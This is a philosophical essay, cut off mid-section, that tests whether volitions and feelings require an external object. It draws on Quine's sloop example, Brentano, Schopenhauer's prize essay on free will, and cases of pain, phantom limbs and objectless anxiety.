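# Do Willing and Feeling Require an External Object? Subject–Object Relations as a Test of Agency

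## The claim and its three parts

Willing and feeling usually concern something, as when people want a job, fear a dog, or try to open a window. Some philosophers conclude from this that willing and feeling are relations between a subject and something outside it, so that a being with no ties to outer things has no goals of its own. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, argued along these lines when he treated willing as a response to an object. Whether this view is right affects how we should think about simple animals, people cut off from their surroundings by sleep or injury, and machines.

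The claim treats several ideas as one, but an ordinary case shows that some can be true without the others. A woman comes home thirsty and wants water, but the water company has shut off the supply.

Her want is a volition, which here means any act or state of willing (wanting, intending or trying to bring something about). Philosophers often distinguish volitions from beliefs by their direction of fit. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains this in terms of function, saying that a belief functions to match the world, while a desire functions to get the world to match it. If she believes that there is water in the pipes, the dry taps make her belief false, but they only leave her want unsatisfied. Her discomfort is a feeling, a state with a pleasant, unpleasant or emotional character, such as a pain, an emotion or a mood.

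Philosophers call the "aboutness" of mental states intentionality. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intentionality has no special link to intentions in the everyday sense, since beliefs and fears have it too. The intentional object of a state is whatever the state is about, whether or not that thing exists. An external object must exist and be outside the subject.

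### Three requirements

The **directedness requirement** is the claim that every volition or feeling has an intentional object. The thirsty woman's want clearly meets this requirement because it is about water, or more exactly about her having some to drink.

The **externality requirement** is the claim that this object must be outside the subject, and therefore real. Her want seems not to meet this requirement, because there is no water in the house and she has no particular water elsewhere in mind. She still wants something, but it is hard to point to any existing thing that she wants.

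The **causal requirement** is the claim that a change in the environment must cause the state. Suppose she remembers a full bottle behind the boiler in the cellar and wants it. The bottle exists outside her, so the externality requirement holds. But neither the bottle nor anything else around her has changed in a way that explains the want. She wants the bottle now because she has gone six hours without drinking, so on the most literal reading, the causal requirement fails.

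Meeting the last of these does not mean having met the others. A week of heavy heat might leave the same woman irritable at nothing in particular. The environment would then have caused a feeling that at least seems to have no object.

### Relief from slooplessness

A defender of externality has a quick reply about the dry house: water does exist, in reservoirs and shops, and her want relates her to that. The usual reason for doubting this comes from the American logician W. V. Quine. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a kind of sailing boat) has two readings. There may be a certain sloop that I want. Or I may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop would do. With "∃x" short for "there is something, x, such that", Quine first wrote the two like this:

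- Relational: ∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x)
- Notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

The relational version claims that there is a sloop the person wants. In the notional version, the sloop's existence is only part of what the person wishes for, so the sentence could be true in a world without boats. Spanish marks the difference by the mood of the verb. *Un perro que habla* means a certain dog that talks, while *un perro que hable* means any talking dog there might be.

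A simple test for the notional reading is whether one can add "but no particular one". Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, takes the distinction to be one between two kinds of mental state, and holds that a person in the notional kind does not thereby stand in a relation to any thing at all. The thirsty woman wants water, but no particular water, so the reservoirs don't help. (Not knowing where a thing is doesn't make a want notional. Crawford's example is a driver looking for what he justifiably believes is the only exit from an unfamiliar car park. His search relates him to that exit even though he could not point to it.)

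Quine's example of hunting unicorns makes the difficulty sharper, because no unicorns exist. Someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, but real creatures can't account for the difference between the two hunts, since the class of unicorns and the class of griffins are both empty. The difference has to lie in what the hunter is trying to find, under some description.

Even when an external object exists, it doesn't by itself determine what somebody wants, because how the person describes it also matters. In Quine's best-known example, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy but does not suspect a respectable man he once saw at the beach, although they are the same man. Quine thought wishing and striving work the same way, so he replaced the relational formula above with a three-place relation between the wisher, the boat and the attribute of having it.

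### Is directedness a relation at all?

The sloop example illustrates a more general problem. Ordinary relations can hold only between things that exist, but aboutness apparently doesn't require its object to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed.

Crane (2001), in *Intentional objects*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true: intentional objects are ordinary existing things; they are what intentional states are about; and intentional states can be about what does not exist. The second is a definition. Denying the third means denying that the explorer Ponce de León was looking for anything when he looked for the Fountain of Youth. Denying the first seems to require non-existent entities, which Crane finds no easier to accept. He responds that intentional objects are not any sort of thing. He takes "object"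 in the sense it has in "object of attention", where "thing of attention" would make no sense. Some intentional objects exist and others don't, and they need have nothing in common except that some subject has them in mind.

If that is right, the directedness requirement does not support the externality requirement. Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern discussion in 1874 and applied it to feeling and willing as well as thought, does not support it either. According to Crane's *Brentano on intentionality*, the objects Brentano had in mind in 1874 existed in the mental act itself. By 1911 Brentano doubted that the mind's reference to an object was a true relation, since only the thinker has to exist. Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Mature Theory of Intentionality*, reads the later view as denying that it is a relation. On this reading, intentionality is an intrinsic property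 of the subject, and to say that someone is thinking of dragons is to say what kind of thinker he is. By the same reasoning, "she wants water" would describe what kind of wanter she is. Kriegel's reading is an interpretation of a few difficult pages, but it shows that one can accept directedness and still deny that it relates a subject to an object.

The externality requirement looks false as a claim about every single want, but it is more plausible as a claim about some states or about whole beings. Many philosophers accept that there are singular thoughts, which nobody could have unless the particular thing they concern existed, and wanting that very bottle may be such a state. As a claim about whole beings, the requirement is that a creature must have some wants with external objects, or must once have had them, before it can have any others. Quine's sloop is no objection to that version,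 because the person who wants just any sloop has plenty of other dealings with boats. A counterexample would have to be a being none of whose wants has ever had an external object, and several of the stranger cases in this literature are attempts to describe one.

### What "caused by the environment" can mean

The causal requirement can be read in three importantly different ways. On a **triggering** reading, a change outside sets the state off now, as when the woman hears a neighbour's garden hose and wants a drink. On a **formative** reading, the outside world shaped the state in the past. She wants the bottle behind the boiler only because she put it there last summer, and wants things from bottles at all because of a lifetime of drinking from them. On a **counterfactual** reading, the state would be different if things outside were different. It is enough that she would stop wanting the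 bottle if someone handed her a glass of water, even if no one does.

The distinction between triggering and formative dependence follows one that the philosopher Fred Dretske drew between kinds of cause. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's moving. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) calls the hardware and programming structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect and not another. A structuring cause can lie inside the system, whereas formative dependence also requires that the shaping came from outside.

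A state can satisfy one of these readings without satisfying the others. Someone in a sealed dark room who wants to go home has a want with a long formative history but perhaps no trigger. Someone who came into existence a moment ago, fully grown, would have no formative history but might respond to everything around her. In ordinary life, most animals' states satisfy all the readings because of environmental coupling, the continuing two-way influence between a system and its surroundings. This is probably why the ambiguity is easy to miss.

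None of the readings does much to explain what a want is *about* when its object does not exist. Some philosophers have proposed a counterfactual account, in which a thought is about Pegasus if Pegasus would cause it in a world where he existed. Crane replies that this explains one non-existent item by another, a causal relation that never holds. That seems a fair objection to a theory of aboutness, but it doesn't affect the counterfactual reading, which is used here only to test whether a system responds to its surroundings.

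### Where "outside" begins

Every version so far relies on a boundary between the subject and the rest of the world, and there are at least three places to put it.

If the boundary is the mind, anything that exists independently of being experienced is external, including the woman's dry throat. If the boundary is the brain, the throat is still external, and so is the blood that reaches the brain. If the boundary is the body, both are internal, and only things like the bottle are external.

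Whether her want has an external trigger depends on where the boundary is drawn. Six hours without drinking have altered her blood, and that change sets off her thirst. The change is external if the boundary is at the brain, but not if it is at the body. An argument proves nothing if it uses the generous boundary to show that all willing has an outside cause, then the strict one to show that some isolated system has no will. This switch is worth checking for whenever someone claims that a being is "cut off from the world".

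### What is at stake

A system is goal-directed if its organisation lets it reach or keep a certain outcome across varied circumstances. Many machines are goal-directed in this sense. A genuine goal is a harder notion. It must belong to the system itself, not merely be ascribed to it by an observer or designer. There is disagreement about what this requires, including whether it requires consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents Galen Strawson as defending the view that desire requires consciousness, and he allows that imaginary beings who can feel but could never act may have desires. A rival theory identifies desire with a kind of reward-based learning, and its defenders must accept that a creature that can neither move nor feel could have desires.

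If the claim about external objects is true, it offers a way around that dispute. One could conclude that a system has no goals by inspecting its relations to its surroundings, without first settling whether it is conscious, which is hard to do for anything other than a human being. Meeting the requirements would prove little, though, because they are only supposed to be necessary for willing.

People may also disagree about which way the evidence points. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* reduces accounts of agency from several disciplines to eight dimensions. One is autonomy, defined as "initiating actions without external elicitation", and the terms Crook groups under it include volition. Crook gives a system that recommends videos a low to moderate score for autonomy, partly because it acts only when a user prompts it. On the triggering reading of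 the causal requirement, willing needs that same dependence on prompts. The two views cannot both be right about willing in the same sense. Someone who finds Crook's view of autonomy plausible and still wants a causal requirement would do better with the formative or the counterfactual reading, since a creature that starts its own actions can still have wants that were shaped by its history or that change with its circumstances.

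Quine called the line between those who wish or strive and those who do not quite do so "a vague and obscure affair". A good requirement should make that line clearer in the cases below.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Schopenhauer's argument that willing responds to an object | All three requirements, in their original combined form |
| Pain, and anxiety about nothing in particular | Directedness |
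| A target-seeking torpedo, and a cat waiting at an empty mousehole | Externality, when the thing sought is absent |
| A bacterium in a food gradient | The causal requirement, and whether meeting it is enough for a genuine goal |
| A fly in a blank arena, and a brain under electrical stimulation | The causal requirement on the triggering reading |
| A brain in a vat, and an accidental duplicate of a person | Externality, and the causal requirement on the formative reading |
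| A dreamer, a paralysed patient and a disconnected brain hemisphere | The causal requirement on the triggering and counterfactual readings, when coupling is weak or missing |
| An agent in a simulated world | Externality, and whether a simulated thing counts as outside |
| A language model, with and without tools | All three requirements, and where the boundary of such a system lies |

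## Schopenhauer: willing as a response to an object

In April 1837 Schopenhauer saw an advertisement for a prize competition run by the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences. The question, set in Latin, was "Can the freedom of the human will be proved from self-consciousness?" (Janaway's translation for Cambridge University Press). Schopenhauer answered no, and the Society awarded his essay the prize in Trondheim on 26 January 1839. Now usually called the *Prize Essay on the Freedom of the Will*, it is the first of two essays in *The Two Fundamental Problems of Ethics* (1841; Cambridge edition 2009).

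Schopenhauer's claim that willing needs an object is one step towards that answer. He was not looking for a test of whether something has a will, and his examples are mostly people and animals that plainly have one. This may be why he does not distinguish between several claims, since only in stranger cases would some of them be true and others false.

### The argument step by step

The essay begins by dividing consciousness in two. Through self-consciousness, a person is aware of his own willing and, according to Schopenhauer, of nothing else. Everything else he knows belongs to what Schopenhauer calls the consciousness of other things. Chapter II then argues roughly as follows:

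1. Whoever wills, wills something. An act of will always has an object, and we cannot conceive of one without it.
2. Self-consciousness contains only the willing, so the object must belong to the consciousness of other things. It is something the person perceives or thinks of.
3. This object occasions the act of will. In that role Schopenhauer calls it the motive.
4. The same object is also the material (*Stoff*) of the act, because the act aims at it and seeks some change in it.
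5. An act of will is therefore a reaction to its motive. Without a motive it could not happen, since it would have neither an occasion nor a material.

Schopenhauer's negative answer to the Society's question follows quickly. To know whether he was free, a person would have to know whether he could have willed something else given the same motive. That depends on how the motive is connected to the willing, and in self-consciousness he is aware only of the willing. He learns from self-consciousness that he can do what he wills, meaning that his body moves as he decides, but not whether he could have decided differently.

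Schopenhauer's argument about free will doesn't depend on where the object is, because he only needs the motive to be something that self-consciousness does not contain. The argument does depend on the object's location if it is used to show that willing requires an external object.

### The food, not the hunger

Schopenhauer uses the word "motive" for the thing that draws or repels a person, whereas in ordinary English a motive is usually a state of mind, such as greed or jealousy. Aguiar de Sousa (2019), in *Schopenhauer's Theory of Agency in Light of His Account of the Affirmation*, illustrates this with eating. Strictly speaking, a person is moved to eat by the sight or thought of food, such as a piece of fruit, and not by hunger. Without a "will to eat" he would never get hungry, but that will is always present, so it cannot explain why he ate this piece of fruit at this moment.

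The example is ambiguous about whether the motive is the fruit or his representation of it (his seeing it or thinking of it). The distinction matters little when the fruit is on the table in front of him, but when there is no fruit, only the representation could be the motive.

Another problem is that steps 3 and 4 equate what occasions a volition with what the volition aims at. The thirsty woman from the previous section wants the bottle behind the boiler, but her wanting began because she had gone without water. Schopenhauer could reply that the thought of the bottle occasions her decision to go down to the cellar, which seems right. Still, she thought of the bottle because she was thirsty, and he already counts thirst as a kind of willing, so the bottle explains the direction of her act better than it explains why she wanted anything.

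### Causes, stimuli and motives

Chapter III approaches the question through causation instead. Schopenhauer holds that every change has a cause and that causes take three forms.

Lifeless bodies are subject to causes in the narrow sense. When one billiard ball strikes another, it loses as much motion as it passes on, and a harder blow has a proportionately larger effect. Plants respond to stimuli such as light, warmth and moisture, as do the parts of an animal's body that work without its awareness. The effect of a stimulus is not proportional to its strength, since a little more warmth may speed up a plant's growth and a further small increase may kill it.

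Motives act only on beings that can know things, which means animals, including people. Murphy (2022), in *'Fine, Invisible Threads'*, quotes Schopenhauer's definition of motivation as "causality that goes through cognition". A stimulus generally has to touch or enter the body and last for a while, whereas a motive only has to be noticed, no matter how briefly or from how far away. In Murphy's example, an owl dives as soon as it sees a vole, though the vole has not touched it.

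Schopenhauer holds that a motive is still a cause and produces its effect with the same necessity as a blow. He writes that a person can no more get up from his chair without a motive than a billiard ball can start rolling before something hits it. This commits him to the triggering reading of the causal requirement.

Schopenhauer thinks an animal's will responds only to what the animal perceives now, whereas a person's will can also respond to thoughts about things that are absent, past or still to come. He compares animal motives to "coarse, visible ropes" and human motives to "fine, invisible threads". So by the middle of Chapter III, the outer object that triggers a person's will may be a thought he has had for years.

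### What character adds

A motive does not produce an act on its own. An unattended wallet may tempt a thief but leave the next passer-by indifferent. Schopenhauer explains the difference by character, the fixed constitution of a person's will, which determines what can move him and how strongly. Character explains why the wallet is a motive for the thief at all, and the motive explains why he steals at that time and place. Schopenhauer thinks the motive and the character together make the act necessary.

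Schopenhauer's best-known illustration is a man standing in the street at six in the evening, after work. The man tells himself that he could go for a walk, go to his club, climb the tower to watch the sunset, or leave town and never come back. He thinks he is free to do any of these things, and that he is just as free when he goes home to his wife instead. Schopenhauer compares him to the water in a quiet pond. Water can rise in high waves or plunge down a waterfall, but only if there is a storm or a drop, and the pond has neither. Likewise, the man could have gone to the theatre only if a strong enough motive had been present or if he had been a different man.

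This gives Schopenhauer counterfactual dependence as well as triggering, because different motives would have led to a different act. But the act depends on what the person knows. He says, in a line that Murphy cites, that motives necessarily have their effect, but they have to pass through cognition first. If someone removed the bottle from the cellar without the woman knowing, she would still want it and go down to look. She would stay upstairs if she mistakenly believed it was gone.

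Schopenhauer comes close to opposing the causal requirement on its formative reading. He holds that character is inborn and never changes. When people seem to have changed, they have only learned new things about what there is to pursue and how to get it. As Aguiar de Sousa points out, he even says that a human being is his own work and not the work of God or his parents. Few people would now accept this view of character, and one could drop it without losing much of the argument. Still, Schopenhauer offers little support for the claim that the outside world must shape what we want.

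### Feelings as affections of the will

Schopenhauer uses "will" more broadly than most people do, to cover grief and toothache as well as decisions such as going home. His list of what self-consciousness contains includes wishing, hoping, loving, rejoicing, fearing, hating and mourning, along with bodily pleasure and pain. He calls these affections of the will, meaning ways in which the will is stirred or thwarted. Pleasure amounts to things going as I will, and pain to their going against my will. If so, a feeling is as much a response to something as a decision is, and the argument covers both.

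Schopenhauer's reasons come from his view that the will and the body are one thing known in two ways, from inside and from outside. He had held this view since *The World as Will and Representation*, his main work, first published some twenty years before the essay. As evidence, Aguiar de Sousa cites Schopenhauer's remarks that every impression on the body immediately affects the will, and that violent emotions disturb the workings of the body. A heart pounding before an exam is a familiar example of the second. This is reasonable evidence that emotion and the body are closely tied, but that claim is much weaker than the claim that they are identical.

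Aguiar de Sousa notes that using the word "will" this broadly seems to weaken the link between will and action. He replies that feelings aim more or less directly at bodily expression, even when none follows. Anger, for example, tends towards hitting someone, even in people who never hit anyone.

Bodily pleasure and pain pose a second problem for Schopenhauer, and a larger one for the present question. He calls them *immediate* affections of the will and denies that they are representations. But a motive by definition works through cognition, by way of a representation. A burn therefore hurts without a motive, and on his own scale the pain looks more like the effect of a stimulus. He can fairly treat fear of a dog as a response to an object, because the frightened person has to notice the dog or at least think of it, but it is much less clear that he can treat the pain of a burn the same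 way. Franz Brentano later tried to find an object for every feeling, including pain.

### Can something imaginary be a motive?

Murphy argues that when a thought is a motive, the thing thought of doesn't have to exist. In his example, he walks past a bakery, sees bread and thinks that some would be nice. He then imagines buying a loaf, wolfing it down and feeling lethargic all afternoon, so he stays outside. He is moved by the lethargic afternoon, which never happens because he stays outside.

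Schopenhauer gives a similar example, though for another purpose. To convince anyone who doubts that motives have real force, he recommends having a third person shout, loudly and in earnest, that the beams of the house are giving way. The doubters will learn that a motive can throw people out of a house as effectively as any mechanical cause. But the beams are sound, so the guests are fleeing a collapse that isn't happening.

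The guests do have an external trigger, because someone really shouted. But they are trying to escape the collapse, not the shout. Schopenhauer's own story thus separates what triggers the willing from what it is directed at, while steps 3 and 4 give both roles to a single object.

A defender could say that even imaginary motives depend on the real world. Schopenhauer thinks reason forms its concepts by abstracting from perception, so nobody could dread the afternoon after the loaf without having met bread and tiredness before. Aguiar de Sousa likewise says that abstract motives still "point to real objects and state of affairs". This is probably the best reply, and it would support a formative requirement on what a person can think about. But it rests on a theory of concepts, so it would apply to daydreams and sums as much as to wants. It also explains only where the contents of the motive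 came from, since Murphy's walker is not avoiding past loaves or past tiredness.

Alternatively, Schopenhauer could accept that the object need only be represented, because his dissertation sorts everything we can know into four classes and puts concepts in one and the will in another. A thought of bread is therefore something other than the will, even though it is in the thinker's head. The argument draws its boundary around the will alone, which is narrower than the mind, the brain or the body. Schopenhauer was also an idealist who held that objects exist only for a subject, so in his view even the loaf in the window does not exist independently of every mind. By "other things" he means only things other than the willing.

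### Does a thought need a desire behind it?

Murphy mainly addresses a different question, whether a belief or thought can move someone without a desire. Several commentators read Schopenhauer as holding that it can't, a view usually traced to David Hume. Bernard Reginster, for instance, takes Schopenhauer to mean that another person's distress moves me because compassion is already part of my character. Murphy thinks Schopenhauer also allows people to act from imagination or recognition, with no prior desire as the source. He points to Schopenhauer's insistence that motives work through cognition, and to his remarks on *Besonnenheit*, the reflectiveness that lets people step back from the present and survey their lives. He also borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's point that what can move a person depends on capacities such as imagination and sensitivity as well as on current desires.

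The Humean can give the obvious reply that the thought of a lethargic afternoon puts off only someone who minds being lethargic. Janaway's account, as Murphy reports it, allows for this, since it takes a motive to combine a representation of an object, a desire for some change in it and a disposition to bring the change about. The bakery example seems unable to settle the matter, because a Humean can always credit the walker with a standing wish to feel well. Murphy also sketches a bolder view, that desires are the wrong kind of state to cause rational action, but he does not claim to have shown that it is tenable.

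The externality requirement doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, since a Humean can agree that the afternoon is only imagined. The dispute does affect how large a role the outside world might still play. If there is always an older desire behind an act of will, that desire may once have had a real object. If Murphy is right, the mere thought of something that does not exist can start an act of will without any earlier desire.

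### A will without an aim

In his main work, Schopenhauer seems to say the opposite of step 1. Each individual act of will has a purpose, he writes, but willing as a whole has none. A man can always say why he wants a particular thing, but if asked why he wants anything at all, or why he wants to exist, he has no answer and will find the question absurd. Schopenhauer thinks the will has no final aim, so satisfying one want only makes way for the next, just as a plant grows from seed to seed without reaching an end point. Aguiar de Sousa explains why only individual acts have a purpose by citing what Schopenhauer calls the law of motivation, the principle that every act of will has a sufficient reason in a prior motive. This law applies only to single acts, and willing as such is groundless.

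So far, this is consistent. Every act of will can have an object without all acts of will sharing the same one, just as every train journey can have a destination without all journeys ending in the same town. Schopenhauer compares character to a natural force. Each fall of a stone has a cause, but in his view it makes no sense to ask what causes gravity.

For Schopenhauer, however, willing as a whole is more than the sum of a person's acts. The will exists before those acts, and it strives even in plants and stones, where it has no consciousness. Either this striving is willing in the sense of step 1, in which case some willing has no object or occasion and the directedness requirement fails within Schopenhauer's own system, or he is using one word for two things.

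One can avoid the choice by leaving the metaphysics aside. Konstantin Kolenda writes in the introduction to his translation, *Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1960), that the essay can be studied independently of it. Character is then a set of standing dispositions, which is close to Aguiar de Sousa's description of it as permanent drives or aims that a person pursues without knowing it. Such aims have general intentional objects. A miser's avarice is for money but not for any particular coins, so it is notional in Quine's sense. Coins are motives for him because he is avaricious, and no motive produced the avarice itself.

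With or without the metaphysics, Schopenhauer would say that a creature to which no object ever appeared, in perception or in thought, never performed an act of will. He would not say that it had no will, because its character would still be there with nothing to bring it out. So anyone who thinks that a being without outer objects has no will at all needs an argument that Schopenhauer did not give.

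### Which requirements does the argument establish?

Schopenhauer takes it as a premise that willing must be directed at an object, and he supports this only by saying that we can't conceive of an act of will without one. That seems good enough for decisions and attempts, since it is hard to know what trying would be if it were not trying to do something. For feelings, the argument depends on his classing them with the will, and even then it fits bodily pain badly.

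Schopenhauer does argue for something like the externality requirement in step 2, but his argument shows at most that a volition must be about something other than itself. It may not even show that the object lies outside the will. A smoker who wants to be rid of his craving for cigarettes has a volition whose object is another of his own volitions, and on Schopenhauer's account he knows that craving through self-consciousness. He might want to be rid of it simply because it is humiliating, and not for the sake of healthy lungs. If "external" only means different from the volition, then even an imaginary afternoon counts as an external object.

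The triggering form of the causal requirement comes from the principle in Chapter III that every change has a cause. This principle implies that an act of will has a cause, but not that the cause lies outside the body or is the thing the person wants. A change in the blood would also satisfy the principle. Experiments, such as those on flies in featureless surroundings, are needed to determine whether animals begin to move without an external trigger.

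If we grant Schopenhauer's premises, he shows that acts of will require cognition. A system can react to a motive only if it can represent one, so a system that represents nothing performs no acts of will, however much it interacts physically and chemically with its surroundings. A system that does represent things might perform acts of will even when nothing it represents is present.

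## Pain and nameless anxiety: feelings that seem to have no object

Schopenhauer's theory of the will fits bodily pain badly. Sir William Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher of the same period, took the simpler view that pain has no object in lectures he wrote in the winter of 1836. His editors published them in 1859, after his death, as the first part of his *Lectures on Metaphysics and Logic*.

Hamilton divides the mind into knowledge, feeling and conation (desire and will). Knowledge and desire have objects, but in pleasure and pain he thinks the state and the awareness of it are fused. He calls feeling "subjectively subjective", meaning that it has no object different from the self. He therefore distinguishes being hungry, which is a kind of pain and concerns only the present, from wanting to eat, which concerns the future. On this view, the thirsty woman's discomfort isn't about anything,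 although her want is about water.

Hamilton denies that feelings have objects, so he rejects the directedness requirement for them. He thinks pleasure accompanies the free exercise of one of our powers, and pain comes when something overstrains that power or holds it back. A dazzling light hurts because it overstrains our sight. The light causes the pain but is not its object, so Hamilton can still accept something like the causal requirement.

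### Brentano's reply

Franz Brentano held that every mental state has an object, so he could not accept that some feelings have none. He replied in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, whose first volume appeared in 1874, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*. Massin writes in *Brentano on Sensations and Sensory Qualities* that Brentano repeatedly called bodily pleasure and pain the most pressing objection to his view.

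Brentano's first argument against Hamilton is that "subjectively subjective" is a contradiction, since there can be no subject without an object. Olivier Massin's earlier paper, *The Intentionality of Pleasures and other Feelings, a Brentanian Approach* (2012), defends Brentano's conclusion but criticizes this argument as too quick, because Hamilton could have said that a feeling's only object is itself. Brentano can't reply that mental states don't refer to themselves, because he thinks they all do. In his view, when someone hears a sound, the sound is the primary object of the hearing, and the hearing is its own secondary object.

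Thomas Reid, whose works Hamilton edited, thought that feeling a pain is simply being pained, just as thinking a thought is simply thinking. "I feel a pain" has the same form as "I see a tree", which suggests that the pain is distinct from the feeling of it, but grammar doesn't settle whether it is.

Massin offers a better argument on Brentano's behalf. If a pain presented only itself, nothing would make it different from a tickle, so it must contain something more that makes it a pain. The sufferer must be aware of this extra ingredient, or it couldn't affect how the pain feels. But then there is an awareness and something she is aware of, which is the structure Hamilton denied. The weak point is the assumption that we can feel a quality only by having it presented to us. Hamilton could say that hurting is a way of being conscious and not something we are conscious of, so the argument will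 mostly persuade people who already doubt that this is possible.

Brentano admits that when someone is burned, there may seem to be only pain, with no sensation of warmth. But he says the person is also aware of a place, such as the foot or the hand, and of a quality there comparable to a colour or a sound. On his account, the feeling is an aversion to this quality. He holds that feelings in general rest on presentations, meaning that we can love or hate only what we have in mind in some way.

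According to Brentano, some feelings are directed at the act of sensing. The pleasure of a harmonious sound is really pleasure in hearing it, and he concludes that "the object to which a feeling refers is not always an external object". From 1907 he applied this view to all sensory pleasures and pains. Massin thinks the change was a mistake. If the pleasure is part of the hearing and directed only at it, the pleasure looks very much like one of Hamilton's feelings that refer only to themselves. The hearing still has the sound as its object, but the pleasure has that object only through the hearing. Brentano's earlier account of pain does not have this problem.

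### An object inside the mind

Even if Brentano is right that every feeling has an object, the object need not be outside the subject. Seron (2018), in *Intentionality and Epistemological Relativity*, quotes Brentano's statement that the objects of outer perception "demonstrably do not exist outside of us". Brentano thought natural science had shown this for colour, sound and warmth. He allowed that something real causes our sensations, but held that what appears to us is at best a sign of that cause. A toothache could therefore have a cause outside the mind and an object inside it.

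In lectures after 1874, Brentano described an act of consciousness and its object as correlates, a pair like parent and child in which neither can be what it is without the other. Seron traces this idea to Hamilton, who held that knower and known are inseparable in the same way. Hamilton had applied the principle only to knowledge, so Brentano was extending it to feelings. The object in this pair is the thing *as felt* or *as thought of*, and Brentano did not think it existed apart from the act, even though the word "correlates" makes consciousness sound like a relation between a subject and something else.

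In 1911 Brentano still wrote that every mental activity seems to be relational, but he now doubted that it was a true relation, since only the thinker has to exist. Neither his earlier view nor his later one supports the claim that feeling requires an external object.

Brentano describes mental states both as having a content and as being directed towards an object. Tănăsescu argues that the second description does not apply to sensation. If that is right, a toothache might have a content (a throbbing at a certain place) without being directed at anything.

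### A toothache and a missing hand

On Brentano's analysis, a toothache has two parts, the throbbing quality in the jaw and the sufferer's aversion to it. Most people would say they notice only one thing. Brentano blames language, because we use the word "pain" for both parts. Massin replies that we also call a dinner "a pleasure" without confusing the dinner with our enjoyment of it. He suggests that distance matters more. We see the moon as separate from us, so we can easily tell it from our seeing of it, but we feel no distance between ourselves and an aching tooth.

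The best evidence that being in pain has two parts, a felt quality and an attitude towards it, comes from pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report feeling pain but do not suffer from it. This is a problem for Brentano, who thought that nobody could feel such a quality without liking or disliking it. Massin's version of the theory explains the condition more easily. He uses "pain" for the quality alone and "unpleasure" for the attitude that normally goes with it, and says that people with asymbolia have pain without unpleasure. On his version, pain is usually the object of a feeling and isn't itself directed at anything.

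However, asymbolia does not prove that suffering is *about* the pain. Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's, distinguished a feeling directed at something from one that merely accompanies the thought of it. Suffering that merely accompanied pain could also be absent in asymbolia.

Several later philosophers, including David Armstrong and Michael Tye, think pain is a perception of damage to the body. On this view, the object of a toothache is the decay or the inflamed nerve, which is at least a real physical thing. Pain sometimes seems to be in a healthy tooth when the damage is in the one next to it, but this need not count against the theory, since perception can be wrong about where things are.

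Phantom limb pain is a more extreme case of the same kind. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), René Descartes describes a girl whose surgeons amputated her gangrenous arm at the elbow and hid the loss from her with bandages. She kept complaining of pain in the fingers of the missing hand. Descartes explained that the nerves that had run from her fingers now ended near the elbow, and that a disturbance there had the same effect on the brain as an injury to the fingers. Researchers still disagree about how much phantom pain comes from severed nerves and how much from changes in the brain.

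The girl's pain at least seems to be about her fingers. A defender of the damage theory can say that the pain represents an injury to a finger that no longer exists, just as a child can fear a monster that never existed. The missing finger is even less of a problem for Brentano, because he thinks the painful quality exists only in the mind even when the finger is there.

Phantom pain is therefore compatible with directedness but hard to reconcile with externality. She complains about her fingers and has never thought about the nerve endings in her elbow. Those nerve endings do exist, and one could defend externality by saying that her pain is about them. But the only reason to call them the object is that they cause the pain, and treating the cause of a state as its object is the same step that created problems for Schopenhauer.

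Her case is less of a problem on the formative reading of the causal requirement, since she once had a hand and presumably learned how a hurt finger feels. The psychologist Ronald Melzack collected reports of phantom limbs from people born without the limb. Such reports are hard to check, but if they are accurate, someone can feel a part of the body that he never had.

### Anxious about nothing

A man wakes at four in the morning feeling dread. His wife asks what he is worried about, and he says "nothing", which is true as far as he knows. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* uses a question like hers to tell emotions from moods. Someone afraid of an escaped tiger can easily say what he fears, but this man cannot.

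Finding the cause of his dread would not answer her question. Mendelovici (2013), in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, gives the example of stress at work that makes someone irritable with an innocent friend. The irritation is directed at the friend, not at the work. Similarly, the man's dread might come from an overactive thyroid, but he is not anxious about his thyroid. He might also be worried about money without realising it. Many people who say they are anxious about nothing probably have a worry they haven't noticed, but it would take more evidence to show that all of them do.

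One response is to believe him. In *I Don't Feel like That! A Phenomenology-Free Approach to Moods*, Cassaghi (2024) lists the philosopher John Searle among those who hold that moods have no object. If they are right about even one case like this, the directedness requirement does not hold for every feeling.

Philosophers who resist this conclusion often do so because they accept intentionalism, the theory that how a state feels depends entirely on what it represents. On this theory, an experience of blue is just the visual representation of something as blue. If the man's dread represents nothing, intentionalism can't explain what it feels like. Cassaghi avoids the problem by denying that moods feel like anything, which seems hard to believe of the man's dread. His view would be easier to accept if the unpleasantness belonged to something that accompanies the mood, such as the man's awareness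 of his pounding heart, but then the unpleasant state would have an object.

#### The world as a whole

*Not in the Mood for Intentionalism* (Bordini, 2017) describes the standard intentionalist answer, which is that moods are about everything. *The Intentionality and Intelligibility of Moods* (Mitchell, 2018) defends a related view, in which a mood presents a person's total environment in a good or bad light. The anxious man would then be mistaken when he says he is anxious about "nothing", because his whole situation seems threatening to him.

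This fits how moods spread. If he thinks about his job, his children's exams or the noise from the boiler, he will find it alarming. But this shows only that he is disposed to become anxious about whatever he thinks of, and he may be lying in the dark without thinking of any of these things. People can also be anxious about the state of the world, and those who are can usually say so. Bordini finds the standard answer unsatisfying.

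If the answer is right, the man's dread meets the externality requirement, but so would any other mood in any creature that has surroundings. The requirement then rules out very little, since a creature could meet it without being related to any particular thing.

#### The state of the body

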